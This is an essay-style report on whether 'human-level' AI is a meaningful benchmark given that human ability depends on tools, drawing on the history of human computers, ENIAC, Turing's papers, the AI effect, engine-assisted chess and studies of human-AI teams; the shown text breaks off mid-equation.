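# Is artificial general intelligence a meaningful target if human-level ability depends on the tools people have?

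## What it means to compare a machine with a person who has tools

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. But human ability depends on the tools people have, meaning anything outside the body and brain that helps with a cognitive task, from pencil and paper to another AI system. A clerk with a pocket calculator outperforms the best mental arithmetician of 1800, and a person with an AI system can seemingly do whatever that system can do. So it is unclear what "human level" means, or whether a machine could ever exceed it.

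### Multiplying two ten-digit numbers

To multiply two ten-digit numbers by the school method, a person works out a hundred single-digit products, arranges them in ten rows and adds up the rows. Each step is easy, but someone doing it in their head has to remember the finished steps while working on the next ones, and most people can't. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who gave the multiplication of ten-digit numbers as an example of a task that human minds are badly suited to because it needs so much working memory.

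A few people still come close. In December 2024, Aaryan Shukla mentally multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or under 16 seconds a pair, a record listed in Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*.

On paper the rows stay where the person wrote them, so anyone patient can do the task, but it is still easy to make mistakes. In 1953 six adults raced OARAC, a computer that General Electric was about to send to the US Air Force, at squaring 8,645,392,175. OARAC took about a thousandth of a second. According to *1953 OARAC Computer*, a hobbyist's page based on a photograph in *Popular Mechanics*, the people took between four and a half and eight minutes, and all six got it wrong. The closest had forgotten to carry a 1 and was off by a trillion, which is only about one part in 75 million.

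With a calculator, the job is mostly typing. The Windows calculator gives the exact answer, 74,742,805,859,551,230,625, to anyone who can type the number in twice.

People work with different tools, so it is unclear which performance counts as the human level. The choice of person can matter as much as the choice of tool. The nineteenth-century calculator Zacharias Dase multiplied two 100-digit numbers mentally in 8 hours 45 minutes, and according to Futility Closet's *The Best of Times* (2005), Gauss thought a skilled mathematician with pencil and paper would need half that time. Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. When a customer asks it for 317 × 913, it fails, and its makers explain that most people fail at that too. Most people could do the multiplication with paper, so the excuse works only if they have none.

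### Where the term came from

The earliest known definition of "artificial general intelligence" appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper on nanotechnology and war by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can stand in for people in industrial or military work. He compared these systems with a brain that has no tools, but he pictured the systems themselves with direct access to number-crunching processors, databases and robotic test benches. He therefore inferred that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability."

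Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't love the term but found the alternatives worse, and that he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

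Many more definitions have appeared since. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, collects a good number of them, including a recent one from Legg, who sets the minimum at a machine that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do." Kahn asks which things and which people. Those are fair questions, and researchers have put a lot of work into them. They have paid much less attention to what tools the people may use, and none of the definitions Kahn collects settles this.

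AI experts surveyed in 2016 and 2022 had to forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page that the research group AI Impacts has since updated, reproduces this definition. The definition requires the machines to work without help but doesn't specify what tools the workers have, so each respondent had to guess whether they had calculators or the previous year's AI systems.

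In practice, many people seem to picture a person with many tools. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how AGI first lost its connection with physical tasks and then came to mean whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. Gubrud, by contrast, used the brain alone as the standard. A standard that includes the internet also changes whenever somebody puts something new online.

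### Three human levels

Some notation helps to keep these apart. Take one task, one way of scoring the answers, and one person or group to represent people in general. Then:

- **m(t)** is the machine's score in year t.
- **h0** is the *unaided human level*, the score of the person with no tools.
- **h(t)** is the *current aided human level*, the score of the person with the tools available in year t, the year of the comparison.
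- **h(y)** is the *fixed-date human level*, the score of the person with the tools of one stated year y. Later inventions do not change it.

*Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* has something close to an official rule for h0. It requires competitors in mental addition to work without help from another person, without a calculating machine and without writing the numbers down. h0 is not perfectly constant, because it includes what people have learned, which is in the brain and so does not count as a tool. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that high schoolers who pass calculus are doing something people could not have done a few hundred years ago. But h0 changes slowly compared with h(t), so treating it as fixed does little harm.

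Researchers who test people alongside machines have to decide which tools the people may use, and their choices differ. The instructions to human participants in *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, allow pen and paper, a calculator, a tablet and translation tools for looking up words, but forbid search engines and AI tools. This resembles a fixed-date level from some year before web search, rather than h0 or h(t), although the tablet doesn't fit that period. In *ChatBench* (2025), participants answer four questions with no external tools and then nine more with the help of an AI chatbot.

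The choice of tools can change who wins. This is presumably why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, requires anyone who publishes a human baseline to describe the participants' resources, such as internet access or biological design tools. The standard explains that testers can underestimate people as well as models, and it mentions calculators as one thing that might improve performance.

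Most AI benchmarks compare a machine working alone with people working without it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to this and want researchers to measure how well people and AI systems work as teams. In this report's notation, they want more measurements of h(t), with the machine counted as one of the person's tools.

### Why a machine might never surpass people

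Suppose the right comparison is with h(t). An odd result follows.

1. What people can do on a task includes what they can do with tools.
2. A working AI system is a tool.
3. People have access to the system.
4. Anyone with access can give it the task and pass on its answer unchanged, which earns a score of m(t).
5. People use the system well, meaning that they depart from its answer only when this improves the score.
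6. Therefore h(t) ≥ m(t) on every task and in every year, and no machine can surpass people.

This holds however good the machine is, because when a better machine raises m(t), h(t) has to rise at least far enough to stay level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, takes this reasoning to its extreme. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine far more capable than people across nearly all tasks, yet people could match it on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. The report treats this as plainly against the spirit of the term, and rules it out by limiting the people in the comparison to the technology of 2010.

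Others accept something close to the conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They think human intelligence is special because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own, so taking the tools away before the comparison would remove what it was meant to measure.

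The result applies to the quality of answers, not their speed or price. Nobody can read out twenty digits in a thousandth of a second, and a person paid to relay a machine's answer costs more than the machine alone. The argument therefore only partly applies to definitions that include "more cheaply", like the one in the expert surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that speed is a human limitation but think it matters in few areas. Where it does, as in the control of nuclear reactors, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

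The inequality also allows h(t) and m(t) to be equal. The gap between them measures what the person adds, so when it is zero, the machine would have scored the same alone. Ten-digit multiplication reached this point long ago, since no one can improve on a correct product. Chess has reached it, or nearly, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the person in a human-machine team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Yampolskiy expects the same in general as AI advances, with the human in such a pair becoming "a useless bottleneck".

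Genewein and colleagues consider defining ASI this way, as a system that performs virtually identically alone and together with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and decide against it, because it might be much more demanding than they want and because they worry readers would forget that people are still needed to get results from an ASI that people find worthwhile. But the definition shows that there is little comfort in the claim that no machine can surpass people who can use it, because the claim would be true even if people contributed nothing to any answer.

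Two of the premises are empirical and could be false. One is that people have access to the machine. The six contestants of 1953 could not use OARAC; they could only compete against it. The premise still holds if "people" means everyone together, since General Electric's engineers could use the machine, but then the human level is the level of whoever controls the best system, and most people may fall well below it. A machine that nobody could direct would be harder to reconcile with this premise, and OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", leaves open that AGI could be such a machine.

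The other assumption is that people use the machine well. They would be guaranteed a score of m(t) if they copied its answer every time, but they sometimes overrule answers that were right. To score higher than the machine, they have to know when it is wrong, and they may not be able to tell on a task they could not do themselves. The studies of human-AI teams that Kulveit and colleagues cite have mixed results.

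### Two conclusions that people draw

Some people conclude that AGI is not a meaningful target. If h(t) goes up whenever m(t) does, a project to build a machine that exceeds human level has no fixed endpoint, and Genewein and colleagues themselves call the human threshold "a moving target". Tools are only part of the case. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one score and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that definitions based on outperforming people let whoever claims to have built AGI choose the tests and the standard for passing. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gathers conflicting definitions, including one that asks for a single system that can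 do three of five set tasks and another that asks for an AI better than the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill.

A different conclusion, drawn from history, is that no ability is permanently out of a machine's reach. Calculation was once skilled mental work that people were employed to do, and then machines took it over. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, compared human abilities to a landscape that water is slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were the lowlands and flooded first, "driving out human calculators and record clerks". Chess and theorem proving were the foothills. Moravec expected even the peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, to be under water within another half century.

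These conclusions compare machines with different levels of human ability. The doubt about AGI as a target concerns h(t), which rises as the machine improves. The lesson from calculation concerns h0, or h(y) for some year y before the machine existed, and those levels stay fixed while m(t) rises past them. Someone could consistently believe that machines will overtake the unaided person on every task and that no machine will ever overtake a person who is free to use it.

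## Human computers and the machines that replaced them

Most of Moravec's "human calculators" were human computers, people whose job was to carry out calculations by set rules, using paper, printed forms, books of tables and eventually desk calculators. When the US Army unveiled the electronic computer ENIAC in 1946, the standard to beat was h(1945), the level of people with the tools of the time. Beating people without tools would have been far easier, but it would not have been useful to the Army.

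### Calculation as paid work

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. Some worked for the *Nautical Almanac*, astronomical tables for British navigators that date from 1767. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes how Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, ran it. Greenwich observatory could not supply enough labour, so Maskelyne paid people around Britain to calculate at home. Each received rules and printed forms that showed when to look up a value and in which of fourteen books of tables. A computer worked out a whole month of lunar positions or tides, an "anti-computer" worked as a check, and a "comparer" looked for disagreements.

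The French engineer Gaspard de Prony split the work much more finely. His project, begun in 1791 as a monument to the new metric system, was to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. De Prony had read Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to make logarithms the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in analysis turned the formulas into numerical instructions. Seventy or eighty workers, who knew only elementary arithmetic, did the additions and subtractions.

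The method of differences made it possible to use such workers. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Someone who knows this can find the next square without multiplying, by adding 2 to 7 to get the next gap, 9, and then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but over a short stretch of the table a polynomial fits them closely, so after a few rounds of taking gaps the numbers are very nearly constant. A worker who starts from the right values can then fill in the stretch by addition alone, without knowing what a logarithm is, and de Prony's workers did this with no tool more complicated than a quill pen.

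Calculating machines spread slowly. Blaise Pascal tried to sell one in the 1640s and mostly failed. The Arithmometer, which dates from 1820, was the first one sturdy enough to manufacture and sell, but people bought only about 500 between 1821 and 1865. By 1910 about 18,000 were in use worldwide, many in insurance offices. Even so, a 1933 survey that Daston cites found that scientists still mostly calculated in their heads with the help of writing and printed tables.

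The *Nautical Almanac* was then switching to machines, and at first this cost more. Its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, put the cost of a table of the Moon's positions at £607 with a leased punched-card machine, against £500 a year by the old method. Later, the new methods as a whole were at least 20% cheaper, partly because Comrie could hire young women on low wages to run the machines.

Two American government agencies hired human computers in large numbers in the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency, started the Mathematical Tables Project in New York in 1938 to give jobs to the unemployed. As in de Prony's workshop, a small group planned the calculations, here under the mathematician Gertrude Blanch, and as many as 450 people carried them out, most of them with pencil and paper. David Alan Grier describes the project in *When Computers Were Human* (2005), the main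 history of the occupation. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, hired its first women computers in 1935 at its Langley laboratory in Virginia to process engineers' wind-tunnel measurements.

### One trajectory by three methods

Artillery crews in the Second World War aimed with firing tables, which gave the angle for each distance and corrections for conditions such as wind and temperature. Each combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), and each table required calculating many trajectories.

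To calculate one, a human computer followed the shell through the air in short steps of time. If x is the distance travelled, y the height, v the speed and g the pull of gravity, and primes mark rates of change, the equations are:

- x″ = −F·x′
- y″ = −F·y′ − g
- F = G(v)·H(y)/C

G is the air resistance at a given speed, which the Army measured in firing tests. H allows for thinner air higher up, and C is a constant for the type of shell.

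*Programming men and machines* (Bullynck, 2015) quotes a 1921 manual that reduced each step of a trajectory calculation to table lookups, addition and subtraction, so the human computer didn't have to multiply or understand the equations. The computer took x′ from the trajectory sheet, looked up log x′ and x′²/100 in a table, and did the same for y′. They added the two squares to get v²/100, used that to look up log G in a second table, and used the height to find log H. They then added log G and log H and subtracted log C to get log F, added log x′ to get log(F·x′), and used the first table to convert that to F·x′.

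*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) gives the time needed to calculate a shell's 60-second flight by three methods. One was the differential analyser, a mechanical device that represented quantities by the continuous motion of its parts. The last column below is each time multiplied by 3,000, for a firing table that needs that many trajectories.

| Method | One trajectory | 3,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
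| Skilled person with a desk calculator | 20 hours | 60,000 hours |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 750 hours |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 25 hours |

ENIAC was thus 2,400 times as fast as the person and finished in half the shell's flight time. The person's time is the least certain of the three. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives it as 12 hours, and Bullynck writes that the analyser was about fifty times faster than a human computer, which also implies 12 or 13 hours. If the person took 12 hours, ENIAC was 1,440 times as fast.

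The last column overstates the labour by hand, because someone who had calculated one trajectory could get similar ones by a shortcut that did not work on the analyser. For several years, the analyser was also faster than people but less accurate. But the Army could not solve the problem by hiring more people. According to the War Department (1946), finishing the tables took about 200 trained human computers in addition to the analysers. Polachek (1997) recalls in *Before the ENIAC* that at one point more than 100 female students were doing the work and the backlog still grew.

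ENIAC also needed people, who took many days to set it up for a new problem, according to the Computer History Museum. The War Department estimated that ENIAC's first problem would have taken trained human computers 100 years of labour. The electronics spent two hours on it, but the whole job took two weeks because people had to review the results and the details of operation. ENIAC was 100,000 times as fast as the human computers if we count only the two hours and assume a working year of 2,000 hours, but 2,600 times as fast if we count the full two weeks. The second figure seems fairer, and it measures ENIAC together with its staff.

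### What became of the workers

Human computers were losing work before machines arrived. In 1831 the *Nautical Almanac* moved its calculations into a single London office. Daston reports that only one member of the old home-working network, a former Cornish miner called William Dunkin, made the move, and he regretted it for the rest of his life. When Comrie brought in machines a century later, half a dozen unmarried women who had passed a competitive examination replaced the retired staff, clergymen and teachers who had calculated at home for extra money.

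Electronic computers then ended the occupation. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, uses human computers as the prime example of people who lost their jobs to a machine that could do something requiring intelligence. Some of them went on to work with the new machines. The Army chose ENIAC's first six programmers, among them Betty Jean Jennings and Frances Bilas, from the women who had been calculating trajectories. A photograph at the National Museum of the United States Army shows four of the Army's "computors" holding boards from ENIAC and three of its successors. At NACA's Langley laboratory, Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a segregated unit of Black women computers, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to others.

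It made sense to recruit human computers as programmers, because a programmer had to break a problem into steps that a machine could follow, and human computers knew the steps. It is unclear how many of them found such work, but a machine that replaced 200 people needed fewer programmers than that.

### Turing's human computer

The theory of computing also started from these workers. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given logical formula is provable. He first had to define a procedure, and he did so by analysing a person calculating on paper.

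Turing's person can see only a few symbols at once and can be in only a limited number of states of mind. At each step, the state of mind and the visible symbols determine what the person does next. The person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square of the paper, and may enter a new state of mind. Turing then describes a machine "to do the work of this computer", with a tape in place of the paper and an internal configuration for each state of mind. In another version, the person takes a break after every step and leaves a note on how to continue. The note replaces the state of mind, so everything needed to continue is on paper.

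Fourteen years later, when there were working machines to describe, Turing used the same comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that digital computers are meant to do anything "which could be done by a human computer", a person who follows a book of rules without deviating from it and has an unlimited supply of paper. Turing noticed that this would be circular as a definition, so he listed a digital computer's parts, but he explained those by the same comparison. The machine's store, for instance, corresponds to the person's paper and rule book. Engineers thought in similar terms. Bullynck quotes a 1949 report from the Army's computing laboratory that compares a machine's internal storage to a human computer's memory and its external storage to the data sheet.

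So the first standard for digital computers was a person with tools, and Turing specified which tools matter. Paper matters because without it the person could not get far into a long calculation. Turing says a desk calculator "is not important", which is right for his purpose, because someone with paper can do every multiplication the calculator can. The calculator saves time, but Turing's person has as much time as the calculation needs.

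By Turing's standard, a person with rules, paper and unlimited time can do whatever any digital computer can do, including one that runs a modern AI system. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce a single word or part of a word. At one operation a second, without sleep, that would take a person more than 6,000 years. ENIAC's advantage over the human computers was also almost entirely speed, so a useful definition of h(t) needs a time limit as well as a list of tools.

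The 1950 paper also contains a second human standard. In the imitation game, now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds comes the answer 105,621, which is wrong by 100. The mistake is probably deliberate, since Turing says later in the paper that a machine playing the game should make arithmetic errors on purpose. He also says that a person pretending to be the machine would be given away immediately by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. The person in the game is therefore less reliable than the human computer, who follows rules on unlimited paper. Turing doesn't specify what tools the person in the game has.

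### How calculation lost its standing

Daston argues that between about 1800 and 1970 people came to see calculation as a mechanical activity rather than an intellectual one. She began the argument in "Enlightenment Calculations" (1994) and returned to it in *Rules* (2022). In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people told stories about the sums Euler, Gauss and Ampère did as children, treating them as early signs of genius. By the late nineteenth century, people with the same gift were performing in vaudeville. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies and attributed their ability to extraordinary memory and attention. One of them lost to a department-store cashier at multiplying by small numbers but won when the numbers were longer.

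The dates make it doubtful that machines caused the change. De Prony's workshop came about eighty years before calculating machines were in wide use, and de Prony already called its methods "purely mechanical". He wrote that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence. The mathematician Charles Babbage liked to repeat this observation, which helped to persuade him that a machine could do the job. So Babbage thought of mechanising calculation because he already saw it as mindless. Daston concludes that calculating machines made human calculators look more mechanical without making the machines look any more intelligent.

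De Prony's remark is weaker evidence than Babbage thought. It comes from the project's manager and concerns people who only added and subtracted. It is a reason to think that addition needs little insight, but it has no bearing on how much insight it took to turn the formulas into additions, which seven or eight other people did. Daston thinks these people are the most interesting of de Prony's staff, because their work grew into what is now computer programming, which has kept its status.

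Other offices help to separate the two causes. William Dunkin's son Edwin started as a computer at Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, in an office with no machines and only a loose division of labour. He later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Computers for the American version of the *Nautical Almanac* worked more or less when they liked. They included the future astronomer Simon Newcomb and the philosopher Chauncey Wright, who finished a year's calculations in two or three months. These people did whole calculations from start to finish, and the job was still a respectable start to a scientific career half a century after de Prony. This fits the view that splitting up the work lowered its standing, and that not everyone who knew of de Prony's tables thought calculation itself was mindless.

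The 1930s are harder to interpret because machines and the division of labour were changing calculation at the same time. Before the machines came, Comrie could tell one man with a master's degree to "Do the Moon Transit" and collect the result four or five months later. Afterwards the same job went to six or seven people with more than a hundred sets of instructions. Machines seem to have lowered the standing of calculation partly by spreading de Prony's way of organising it. They must also have had some effect of their own, since calculating prodigies kept their prestige for decades after de Prony and lost it around the time that machines became common. In treatises on calculating machines, writers also liked to argue that great calculators are rarely great mathematicians.

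Employers gave the divided and mechanised work to people they could pay little, increasingly women, and work done by badly paid people tends to look unskilled whatever it involves. Calculation now required less understanding, but it was still exhausting and took as much concentration as before. Operators of one French railway's accounting machines went through sixteen steps for each calculation and had to check the machine constantly. On another line, even a manager devoted to efficiency thought that six and a half hours of punching cards was the most anyone could do in a day.

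### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, called it an "odd paradox": when an AI program works, other fields absorb it, and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made a one-line version famous as Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said he had actually defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. That is a claim about what people are willing to call intelligent, whereas the version in Hofstadter's book could be only about what researchers choose to work on.

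Weber thinks that nearly all computing once met the definition of AI. In 1955 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described the aim as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Whether ENIAC meets that definition depends on who is judging and when. Someone who admired the young Gauss for his calculating might have said it did, but by 1946 the War Department was describing long calculations as "drudgery" and assuring the public that ENIAC "cannot do creative thinking".

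One explanation of the AI effect is that people are protecting their own status. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes to Hofstadter the view that when a machine acquires an ability that had seemed uniquely human, people reclassify the ability as merely mechanical so that humanity stays special. Calculation fits this explanation badly in one respect, because de Prony had no machine to feel threatened by. If he was protecting anyone's status, he was protecting the status of educated people against his own workers.

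The other explanation is that people learn something about the task. Before de Prony, a page of new logarithms was good evidence that whoever calculated it understood logarithms. He showed that people who knew only elementary arithmetic could produce such pages under instruction, and calculating machines later showed that the arithmetic could be done without a mind. Someone who then concluded that calculation takes less intelligence than it had seemed to was drawing the right conclusion from the evidence. AI researchers also had to revise their views. According to Weber, after computers had mastered mathematics and logic, the pioneers hoped that "mere animal processes" such as seeing and walking would soon follow, but those turned out to be much harder.

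The explanations can be tested by how people judge one another. People who have learned that a task needs little intelligence should stop treating it as a sign of intelligence in humans too, whereas people who want to protect human status would keep praising humans for it and make an exception for the machine. People still admire a feat of calculation like Aaryan Shukla's, but hardly anyone would take it as proof of a great mathematical mind. So in this case, people seem mostly to have learned that the task needs little intelligence.

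The same may not be true of later cases. Anyone who says that a task needed less intelligence than it seemed to should be able to explain how a machine does it without that intelligence. This is easy for a desk calculator, because the gears that carry the 1 are visible. It is much harder for a language model, whose workings researchers only partly understand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives "just a computation" as the usual reaction, but that phrase doesn't explain how the machine does the task. Scientific American reports that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 and that this barely made the news. People may have learned by then how easily a machine can fool a judge in a short conversation. But the test had been the best-known standard for machine intelligence for 75 years, and losing interest in it just as a machine passed looks more like changing the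 standard.

Turing had expected usage to change in the opposite way, predicting that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Some people now say that AI models think, but others still contradict them.

The AI effect is a second reason why the AGI target can move. A definition that covers "most or all cognitive tasks" depends on what counts as a cognitive task. If people stop counting a task as cognitive once a machine can do it, only tasks that machines can't do will remain, and no machine will qualify even if human tools never improve again. Fixing h(y) at the tools of one year does not prevent this, so the definition would also have to fix its list of tasks in advance.

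## Chess with engines, and whether the person still adds anything

Chess players compete under separate rules with and without their most important tool, the engine, a program that calculates which move is best. At an ordinary tournament, a player who consults an engine during a game is cheating. Chess websites run software to catch players who do this, according to former world champion Garry Kasparov in a passage quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. The ordinary world championship therefore tests something close to h0, the unaided human level, and the correspondence championship tests h(t), the level of people with current tools.

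Even when they play unaided, players benefit from machines, because they train with engines and remember what they learn. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that "humans today are starting to play more like computers". But unaided play has been improving since long before engines. In the 1886 match that made Wilhelm Steinitz the first world champion, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes this change to greater skill, since modern players make far fewer mistakes.

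### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion, beating Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had won their previous match, in February 1996, by 4 points to 2. He played both matches without tools, so the results compare the machine with the unaided ability (h0) of the best player alive.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?*, Kasparov claimed he lost in 1997 only because people had intervened in the machine's play, and he was still furious two years later. If he was right, he lost to people with a machine, which may well have been a stronger opponent at the time than the machine alone. The dispute soon stopped mattering, because programs on ordinary desktop computers won clear victories over people in 2005 and 2006. Nobody has staged a major match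 of this kind since, and even programs on phones can now beat the strongest players.

Kasparov responded to Deep Blue by proposing that people and computers play as partners. He called this "advanced chess" and hoped it would produce the highest level of chess ever played. In June 1998 he tried it in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game, the engine Fritz 5 and, in some games, a database of about a million past games. The players chose every move themselves. The six-game match ended 3–3.

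The best-known result came from a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, which let people enter with any combination of teammates and computers. Several grandmasters entered with engines. Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer in the world, also competed, using two machines that ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both machines went out before the quarter-finals. When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet.

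Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that the winners were two amateurs, Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated 1398, who used three computers. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, so Cramton without a computer would expect about one point from 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

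Kasparov, quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, credits the amateurs' win to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concludes that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat both a strong computer and a strong player who uses a machine badly. This was only one tournament, though, and an entry from Hydra won the next one in the series. Three computers may also be better than one even if nobody coaches them. Still, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel also beat Hydra around that time, winning two games and drawing a third in a match that took months, so a person could evidently still add something in 2005.

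### What happened to the human partner

Correspondence chess has a much longer record. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals. Players in the early finals relied on printed books.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
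| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The apparent recovery in the 32nd final came mostly from one player, who lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without that player's games, the draw rate is 116 out of 120, or 97%. In the next final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws. A month later, Uski (2023) reported nine wins in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, but they appeared only after Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, had died with games unfinished. Another contributor to the thread had guessed that if anyone won a game, it would be because an opponent miscopied the engine's move.

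Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final with two wins and fourteen draws, denies that the best computer simply won. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, describes the new ideas in his games as "computer checked but human inspired and directed" and thinks engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. In one of his examples, a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he played a new twelfth move that engines had missed because it appeared to lose a piece in a shallow search. He had prepared the move before the game began, and he won.

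Edwards is gloomier in another article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he writes that everything changed once engines began to use neural networks. One of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. In another game he tried to exploit the engines' weakness at planning by slowly forcing an opponent's pawn down the board. By move 71 the pawn had advanced one square. He thought he could force it one square further, but that would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried something else, and the game still ended in a draw. He now thinks slow manoeuvres like this may be people's main remaining hope.

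A high draw rate doesn't prove that people contribute nothing. Two players with the same engine will often draw if neither adds anything or if both add the same amount. And if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as Steinitz believed, a person could find slightly better moves than the engine and still not win, because the opponent's engine never makes a big enough mistake to lose.

Contests between aided people and engines alone are better evidence, but there have been few of them. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine came first and the best team of a person and a computer came third. Kasparov said that year that a team with the right operator could still beat the best computers. The tournament and the draw rates are not conclusive, but together they suggest that the person now adds almost nothing. The person may even weaken the team, since people make copying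 errors.

### Experiments with people, AI and both together

The argument that no machine can surpass people who can use it assumes that people use it well. Chess is a favourable case for that assumption, because correspondence players are experts with plenty of time and years of practice with engines. Experiments on other tasks have tested the assumption with more ordinary users.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

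The effect of combining people with AI differed significantly between two types of task. It was −0.27 when people had to choose among a fixed set of options, and +0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The positive effect was not significantly different from zero, and only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think a creative task often has some parts that suit people and others that suit AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions.

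Who was better to begin with mattered even more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, and this is the result that bears on the argument.

Some arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. Let c be the share of tasks on which the person replaces a wrong machine answer with a right one, and d the share on which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Then

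h(t) = m(t) + c − d

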